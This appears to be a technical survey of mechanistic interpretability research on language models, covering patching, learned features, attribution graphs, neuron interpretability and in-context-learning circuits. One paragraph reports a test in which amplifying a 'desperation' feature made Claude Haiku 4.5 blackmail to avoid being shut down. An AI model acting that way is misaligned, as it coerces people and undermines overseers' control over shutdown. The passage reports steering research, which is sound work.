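A patch can affect the answer directly or through later heads and MLPs. To isolate the direct effect, researchers repeat the patch while holding every later component at its unpatched output. If a patch at "is" raises the lead of "Austin" by 6 normally but by only 1 with the later components held fixed, about five-sixths of the effect is indirect. A patch at "Dallas" has no direct effect on the prediction at "is", because the unembedding there uses only the vector at "is".

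### Which readable features steer the answer

Researchers usually label a feature by the texts that activate it most and the words it directly promotes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results from May, includes a case where both kinds of evidence are misleading. When the prompt asked for the colour of grass, two features that seemed to stand for "green" were active on the same token in similar middle layers. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other left the answer unchanged.

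The two features influenced different later features. The one that changed the answer fed into features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other fed into features for writing colour codes. When the prompt asked for green's code instead, suppressing this other feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Whether a model uses a feature therefore depends on the question.

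The team then built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random ranking would average 0.5. When Claude was given only the texts that most activated each feature, the score was 0.457. Adding the words each feature promotes improved the score to 0.446, while adding the later features it influences instead improved it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, the score was 0.355. Indirect effects are evidently informative, but the predictions were poor even with them, so steering is still the only reliable test.

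Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to use blackmail in a test scenario where an AI system could do so to avoid being shut down. Anthropic found several features related to desperation, and amplifying one of them made the model blackmail. The others had no such effect and seemed to be about discussing desperation rather than acting on it.

### Supporting the right answer or any answer

Models also use information when they give wrong answers. Information supports the correct answer only if it raises that answer's score relative to the scores of wrong answers. Raising the correct answer's probability isn't enough, because an edit can do that just by making the model more confident.

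Suppose the correct answer, "Austin", has a logit of 2, "Houston" has a logit of 1, and all other words have negligible probability. The probability of "Austin" is 73%. An edit that doubles both logits raises it to 88%, although it adds no information about Texas. If "Houston" had been ahead by the same margin, the same edit would have cut the probability of "Austin" from 27% to 12%. Researchers can distinguish edits that add information from edits that only change confidence by testing them on runs where the model is wrong as well as on runs where it is right. This matters most in late layers, where some models adjust their confidence after the answer has been determined.

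A general preference for one answer can also look like knowledge. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, separates the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A model that calls 90% of true statements true, but also 80% of false ones, has a d′ of only 0.44. A model with rates of 70% and 20% has a d′ of 1.37, even though it recognises fewer of the true statements.

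Laubrock tested six open base models and their further trained versions on statements with and without negation. Probes could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers. Probes also did well on a second task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but the models' answers often ranked AI texts as more likely to be human than the human ones. A preference for answering "human" can't explain this, because it would shift all the texts equally without changing their order. The models must have relied on something that favored the wrong answer.

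### First hops that come too late

A model can know both facts needed for a two-hop question, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and still answer it incorrectly. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) compared right and wrong answers to such questions in six Llama and Pythia models. They excluded questions that a model could answer without the song or without the word "performer". Among the questions a model got wrong, they kept only those where it answered each half correctly on its own.

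To find when the model had worked out the middle step, John Lennon, researchers copied the vector at "Imagine" into a separate prompt that led the model to describe what it encoded. They did the same with the vector at the last word to find when Yoko Ono appeared. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, Lennon first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and 11.9 when it answered incorrectly. The first sign of critical information moving to the last word came at layer 10.2 in correct runs and 7.5 in incorrect ones. In the incorrect runs, information seems to have moved before the model had identified Lennon.

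Biran and colleagues suggest that when a model completes the first hop late, only the upper layers are left for the second, and these may lack the necessary fact. They tested this with back-patching, which means taking a vector from a higher layer, inserting it at the same position in a lower layer, and letting the model continue. The model can then use its lower layers again. Back-patching corrected 32 to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position.

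This evidence is weaker than it looks because a wrong answer counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, so some successes could be luck. Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, added a control that inserts a vector from a different prompt, and found only small and unstable gains from back-patching in the small model SmolLM3-3B. The delay also isn't universal, since in two of Biran and colleagues' six models the middle step appeared slightly earlier in wrong runs than in right ones.

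Other work supports the idea that upper layers can't do the second lookup. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on questions that combined some of them. The model learned all the individual facts, but it failed on new questions whenever the second fact had never been the second half of a training question, even though it got the middle step right. In their explanation, when the model learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers learn only to pass it to the output, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact from a middle step. When the researchers made the upper four layers share the weights of the lower four, the model answered all types of question. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) cites a related finding that letting lower layers attend to higher ones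 improves answers to multi-step questions.

Longer chains don't fit a strict sequence of hops. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used the same reading method on questions with up to four hops and found the expected order with two. With four, Llama 3 8B's final answer became readable at the last word (layer 4.2 on average) before the first middle step became readable at the subject (layer 5.6). They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention heads pick out the relevant one. On this view, a model fails when its recall or its selection is too weak.

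An answer that can be read from early layers may be only a guess from the surrounding words, so we need to test whether it affects the output. Liu and colleagues corrupted early-layer activations at the last few words. In the older model GPT-J, this did more harm than corrupting the subject, but in Llama 3 8B it did much less. Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, apparently relied less on the early guess.

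How well models combine facts also depends on how they learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could succeed when one of the two was a real fact learned in pretraining. Newer models are much better at combining real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt gave models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the number of Colorado's seats in the House of Representatives, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini's 60% was with 300 filler numbers after the question, and without them it got 46%. Filler adds positions but no layers, so having too few layers can't be the only reason for the failures.

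### Facts a model encodes but does not state

Two-hop failures concern facts that a model can state separately. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that it fails to state at all. They measure knowledge of a question by pairing each correct answer with each plausible wrong one:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of producing the answer or of judging it true. It can also come from a linear probe on the model's activations after the model processes the question and a proposed answer. If the probe gives a higher K than every output-based score, the model encodes knowledge that it doesn't express.

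One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The two correct and four wrong candidates form eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The output probabilities ranked three of these pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. The probe ranked all eight correctly.

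Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best output-based score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues note that a probe for true answers might only be detecting the model's uncertainty. Recognising that "BMW" is doubtful doesn't require knowing that "Volvo Buses" is right. Their measure reduces this problem by comparing answers to the same question, so a general signal that the question is hard can't help the probe distinguish them.

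A more serious limit is that the probe reads activations computed after the model has processed the correct answer. People often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and models may be similar. The result shows that the weights store enough information for the model to recognise "Volvo Buses", but the name may never have been in the activations while the model was producing "BMW". If so, the model failed to retrieve the fact, whereas Laubrock's base models failed to use information already present when they answered.

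### When an intervention misleads

Researchers often patch only one direction in a vector, to avoid changing anything else. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this can change the answer through a pathway the model wasn't using. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is +1 for Texas and −1 for California, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 on normal prompts, but later layers would turn a positive value into "Austin". Patching the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a Texas run, (1, 0), into a California run, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the model answers "Austin", and the patch appears to have changed a state the model normally uses.

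Copying the whole vector would have given (1, 0) and left the answer unchanged. It is therefore suspicious when patching one direction changes the answer more than patching the whole vector. Makelov and colleagues ask for additional evidence that the model normally uses the direction, but they don't reject the method. In this example, patching each number separately would also expose the problem, because neither patch changes the answer.

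Edits can also push activations outside the range seen in training, so a changed answer may show only that the edit broke the model. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) reports that repeated back-patching lowered accuracy in all but one combination of model and task, and attributes the drop to activations leaving this range. One safeguard is to compare an edit with a real activation. Serval learned edits that move a predicted weekday forward by a chosen number of days. In the later layers of SmolLM3-3B, they changed the answer as intended 64 to 73% of the time, within a few percentage points of the rate for inserting the vector from a real run with the target day. Edits learned from wrongly paired examples did so 9 to 21% of the time. An edit that only broke the model would be unlikely to produce the intended day as often as the correctly paired edits did.

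The most general objection is to claims that a network follows a particular algorithm, such as finding the state and then its capital. Researchers test such claims with a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. If changing "state" through the map always changes the answer as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm, so even a network that had memorised "Austin" would pass the test.

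Most studies avoid the problem by using linear maps, but this assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly. Without that assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to limit the maps. Powerful probes raise a similar difficulty because they can do the task themselves. A partial answer is to allow only maps that the next heads or MLPs could compute, and to test them on prompts that weren't used to fit them. Success would then be evidence about information that the network itself can read, though the test could still miss a variable encoded in some other form.

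## What a mechanism is made of and how one is traced

A mechanism is a set of parts, the connections between them, and the algorithm they carry out together. Naming the parts that carry out each step makes it easier to test a claim that a network follows a particular algorithm. For the Dallas prompt, the parts might be one group of neurons that turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and another that turns "Texas" and "capital" into "Austin". The connections are the routes through the residual stream and the attention heads by which the first group affects the second. The algorithm is a two-step lookup that finds the state from the city, then the capital from the state.

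Knowing where an effect is largest isn't enough to identify the mechanism. Patching might show that the vector at "Dallas" matters most in the lower layers and the vector at "is" in the upper ones, but a model that had memorised the whole sentence could produce the same pattern. A description of behaviour isn't enough either, because "the model names the capital of the state a city is in" fits both a two-step lookup and a table with one entry per city. We can distinguish the lookup from the table by changing the model's internal representation of the US state.

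The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates methods along similar lines. Many methods rank heads, neurons or layers by their effect on the output. Circuit discovery instead looks for directed connections between them, and aims for a small set that can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network. A circuit shows the parts and their connections, but the researcher still has to work out the algorithm from what each part does, which is much easier if each part does one recognisable thing.

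### Heads, neurons and superposition

The largest candidates for a mechanism's parts are attention heads and whole MLPs. A model has few enough of them to ablate one by one, and a head's attention weights show which positions it copies from. However, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) points out that such large components do many unrelated jobs across different texts.

Neurons are much smaller units, and a description of all the neurons in an MLP covers everything it computes. Such a description is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) contrasts a neuron that responds to French text with one that responds to six unrelated phrases.

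The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives an example with three neurons, in which the first and second together mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so pairing them adds no concepts, but 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. Each of the 100 neurons then helps represent 99 concepts, so it looks meaningless on its own.

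Superposition causes interference between concepts. In the example, a text about a cat on a chair activates all three neurons, which falsely indicates bread as well. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once. This is plausible for language, since any one sentence involves very few of the concepts a model can represent.

### Learned features

If networks use superposition, researchers need to recover the combinations. A sparse autoencoder does this with a second network, trained to rewrite a vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

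a = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |a_j|

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, a_j is the activation of feature j, and row j of W_dec is that feature's direction. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes most activations to zero. In an early demonstration published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

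A sparse autoencoder shows what a vector contains but not how the network computed it. A transcoder has the same structure but learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features can therefore replace the MLP's neurons, and a researcher can calculate how one feature affects another without going through the MLP's nonlinear function.

Both kinds of dictionary miss part of what the model does. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated in 2024 that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream made the model predict as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

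Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The features were even narrower in larger dictionaries. A general feature can also stop responding to cases that have their own specific features, so it might represent only "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

A convincing label also doesn't prove that a feature is real. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

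### The case for returning to neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons did not test neurons fairly because they used the numbers in the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons' activations. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favours aligning meaningful quantities with individual neurons during training. Nothing comparable favours aligning them with individual numbers in the output.

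Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output numbers. With a more accurate estimate of each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and sparse-autoencoder features no longer had an advantage.

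A small circuit is of limited use if nobody can understand its parts. Late in 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons are understandable. One of them, Nick Cammarata, had helped build the original case for superposition. In current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs, or poles, can have different functions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

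Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to neurons whose function expands to related cases during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one function.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that divides its MLPs into experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations in each run raised prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Using these descriptions, a second model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well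 enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from ablating that neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

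The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the model seems to recall it through several interpretable paths. This addresses the objection that facts are spread over too many neurons to interpret.

### What defenders of learned features can answer

The 1% figure is weaker evidence against superposition than it appears. Superposition works best when concepts that share neurons rarely occur together, so even under superposition a neuron should seldom express two of them at once. The figure also depends on the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read the neurons' outputs. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some of the text positions used to build this lens contribute very noisy gradients.

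Direct comparisons have also favoured learned features. When Ameisen and colleagues used a language model to score interpretability, transcoder features did substantially better than neurons, even with weak neuron activations set to zero. Ameisen and colleagues used older models than Goodfire did, so this result may not hold for current ones.

Neurons may be too numerous to follow even if each one can be read on its own. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. inneratom-ai also notes that Tigges and colleagues left the expert shared by all tokens intact. Their method kept 7.8% of the active neurons in the selected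 experts, but about 18% when the shared expert is included.

Unusual inputs may be harder to explain than ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing the neuron descriptions on gibberish, on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around its safety training.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that in practical tests, selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons are a reasonable first choice because they need no extra training and are already part of the model. Learned features are still worth training if they combine hundreds of neurons into one concept and a researcher can show that the model uses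 that concept.

### Tracing a circuit step by step

The best-known form of circuit tracing uses learned features. Ameisen and colleagues begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and help to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = sum over k ≤ ℓ of W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The vector x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the reconstructed MLP output. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

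The transcoder then replaces the MLPs. In an 18-layer research model, the replacement gave the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. To correct the remaining differences on a particular prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. They also freeze the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values in the original run. The adjusted replacement gives exactly the original output, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features.

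The contribution of a source s to a target t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s → t) adds up all the direct routes between them, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph.

Suppose a graph has only three nodes: a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 2, a "Texas" feature with a threshold of 1, and the logit for "Austin". The weights are invented.

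| Edge | Source activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" → "Texas" | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| "Texas" → "Austin" | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| "Dallas" → "Austin" | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

"Texas" receives 3, above its threshold, so its activation is 3. "Austin" receives 2.4 through "Texas" and 0.6 directly, for a logit of 3.0. The two-step route therefore supplies 80% of the logit and the direct route 20%. If the original model's logit were 3.5, an error node would supply the missing 0.5.

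Real graphs can have millions of edges, so the next step is to prune them. The algorithm ignores the signs of the contributions and rescales each node's inputs to sum to 1. To calculate a node's influence on the output, it multiplies these shares along each path from the node to the output and adds the results. In the example, "Texas" has an influence of 0.8 on "Austin". "Dallas" has an influence of 0.2 + (1 × 0.8) = 1, because every path in this graph starts there. The algorithm then removes the nodes with the least influence. With the default settings, this cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about ten and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%.

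The pruned graph is a hypothesis about the original model, since the replacement model might reach the same output in a different way. To test it, researchers change features in the original model, often by reversing the sign of their activations. In the example, reversing "Texas" should change the logit for "Austin" from 3.0 to 0.6 − 2.4 = −1.8. A much smaller drop would suggest that the original model uses other routes.

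Across pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. This agreement is fairly good, but the tests of individual mechanisms were often lenient, because Ameisen and colleagues typically changed several features together and used whichever range of layers had the largest effect.

According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability tools, several groups have since re-implemented the method for small open models. Arora and colleagues trace circuits directly through the neurons, so they need no transcoder and have no reconstruction errors, but they still freeze attention.

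### What the graph leaves out

A graph built with frozen attention doesn't explain why a head attends to some tokens more than others. In the toy graph, the weight of 0.3 from "Dallas" to "Austin" might include the contribution of a head at "is" that puts 60% of its attention on "Dallas". The graph treats that 60% as fixed. The intervention check doesn't explain it either, because Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention fixed there.

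For some prompts, the graph leaves out the most important part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph linked the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened through attention.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover such cases. It split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query's side and one on the key's. This makes the graphs much larger, because with 100 active features at each of two positions, a single head has 10,000 possible pairs.

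Error nodes leave a different gap because they affect later features but have no inputs of their own, so tracing stops at them. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse.

The graphs also normally contain only active features. If a model answers a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" feature, that feature won't appear. Researchers can find it by comparing the prompt with a similar one that the model declines to answer, but they have to suspect its role first.

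Even a complete graph is accurate only near the original activations. If the activation of "Dallas" in the toy graph fell from 2 to 0.6, "Texas" would receive 0.9 and switch off. The logit for "Austin" would then be 0.18, whereas scaling down the original contributions would give 0.9. In the real replacement model, small differences from the original model also build up. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but they matched much less well after many layers.

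A cross-layer transcoder can also make a mechanism look shorter than it is. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the original model does build up the signal over many layers, the graph doesn't show this.

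An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt. A general mechanism would need weights that apply to all prompts, but millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue that even perfect features would have this problem, because the stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Ameisen and colleagues reduce the problem by counting connections more heavily when the two features are often active together. But this also hides cases where one feature reliably prevents another from becoming active, since those two would rarely be active together.

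## Mechanisms found for different tasks

Before calling a circuit the mechanism for a task, researchers need to show that the same parts perform the same function on other prompts, and ideally in other models. They have shown this much more fully for some tasks than for others. For example, dozens of models contain the attention heads that copy repeated text, while the best-known circuit for the Dallas prompt comes from a single model.

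### Copying repeated text

Kim's two-stack models copied repeated text in two steps. One head recorded at each token which token came before it. When that earlier token appeared again, another head found the record and copied the token that had followed. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pair of heads in ordinary transformers, where the copying head, called an induction head, is in the higher layer. An induction head works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occur in ordinary text, so it can't be a table of memorised phrases. Researchers can therefore find induction heads easily by giving the model a random sequence twice and measuring how much each head, during the repeat, attends to the token that followed the current one the first time.

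Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads explain most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to improve its predictions using earlier text in the prompt, without changing its weights. They measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In language models with more than one layer, induction heads formed at the point in training when this measure suddenly improved. Ablating the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning. For large models, they had mainly correlational evidence, and they described their case as preliminary.

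Later work found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that raise the probability of a word's second token before the model has produced the first, since such heads are probably copying the whole word. These "concept" heads attend to the last token of a word, where the early layers have assembled its meaning, whereas "token" heads attend to the next token to be copied.

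Token heads and concept heads had different functions in four models with about 7 billion parameters. Ablating the token heads stopped Llama 2 7B from copying nonsense but left its translations intact. Ablating the concept heads made it worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since either kind of head can copy them. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, and Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The separation was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

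### Learning a task from examples

Neither kind of copying can complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt. The model has to infer the task from the examples and apply it to Egypt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found a small group of heads that carry information about the task to the last position.

To find these heads, Todd and colleagues averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that Greece might go with Beijing, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts:

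effect = P(right answer, shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced) − P(right answer, shuffled prompt)

In GPT-J, a 28-layer model from 2021, the function vector for a task is computed from the ten attention heads with the largest average effect over all tasks. It is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that one task. Adding this vector about a third of the way through the model's layers made the model do the task without examples. Across six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

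Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

The same antonym vector turns "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot". A fixed vector that made these changes directly would have to point in opposite directions for the two words, so the antonym vector must cause later layers to look up the opposite rather than contain the answer itself. This fits the finding that adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, presumably because too few layers remained to carry out the task.

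Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each type, they took the top 2% of heads by score. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But the two scores were correlated, so ablating induction heads may also remove heads that help carry function vectors.

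When Yin and Steinhardt left those shared heads in place, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did little more harm than ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models. The two groups used "in-context learning" to mean different abilities. Repetition makes many tokens late in a text easier to predict, but it doesn't help a model with tasks such as naming a country's capital.

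Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may help a model learn the more complex function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads formed after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but the reverse never happened.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, discouraged copying while training a model with a billion parameters. They ignored its errors wherever the next token could be predicted from an earlier pair of tokens, which was the case for 31.7% of the training text. This cut its accuracy at repeating random sequences by 66% relative to an ordinary model. On 34 tasks that require new answers, it scored 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, it scored 22.1%, against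 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed. Strong induction heads are therefore not a necessary stage in training, though the model developed some weak ones, which may have been enough to help.

### Completing an abstract pattern

Some tasks require the model to copy a word from the prompt according to a rule. Take the examples "oil pig oil" and "sun cup sun", followed by the unfinished "hat key". The rule is ABA, so the answer is "hat". An ordinary induction head can't find it, since "key" has not appeared before. Llama 3 70B completed 95% of such prompts correctly with randomly chosen words, for both ABA and ABB. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced its answers to three kinds of head:

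1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads at the third word of each example attend to the earlier word that matches it. They mainly copy that word's place in the example, so the second "sun" is marked as an A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the last position attend to the third words of the examples and predict that the next word will also be an A.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the A of the unfinished example and copy "hat".

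Yang and colleagues used patching to separate a word's role from its identity. In "sun cup sun" and "cup sun sun", the third word is the same, but its role is A in the first and B in the second. Patching activations between runs with these two patterns shifted the model towards the other answer. The patches worked at the third words in early layers and at the last position in middle layers, as the account predicts. When they kept the rule the same and swapped the words in the unfinished example, patches worked in later layers, where the retrieval heads are.

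Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly brought the probability of the right answer to nearly zero. Ablating the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers did so only when almost no heads were left. The patching and ablation experiments each used only 20 prompts, and two rules about repeated words are a narrow test of abstract reasoning. The heads' outputs also retained some information about the particular words, so A and B are only approximate symbols. The first kind of head also appears in small transformers trained from scratch, as Li and Webb (2026) found in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*

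### Keeping track of who has what

In the ABA task, a model keeps track of roles that are the same in every example. It faces a different problem in a text that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Both countries have the same role, and the model has to remember which one belongs to Bob. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that it labels each pair. The vector at a country is then a sum,

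vector(country, pair k) = f(country) + b(k)

where f encodes the country and b(k) is the label of the k-th pair. The vector at a name has a matching label. When the prompt asks about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches Bob's.

If the labels are simply added, it should be possible to swap them without changing the names or countries. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two countries' labels by averaging over many texts, then added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second. They did the same for the names. LLaMA 30B answered questions about the original text with the following accuracy:

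| Labels swapped | First person (%) | Second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries only | 0 | 3 |
| Names only | 0 | 1 |
| Names and countries | 97 | 99 |

Swapping one set of labels made the model pair each person with the other's country. Swapping both sets restored the right answers, which would be very unlikely if the edits had just damaged the vectors. Random vectors had almost no effect. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model, and labels taken from one task worked in others. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism instead of binding labels.

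Two pairs are an easy case. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups, in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found three ways of retrieving the answer. To separate them, they patched the vector at the last position from one prompt into another:

- The original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
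- The other prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

In the second prompt, the answer is in the second group. If the patched vector encodes "the second group", the model should answer "jam" in the original prompt. If it encodes "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it points directly to "pie", the model should answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, respectively.

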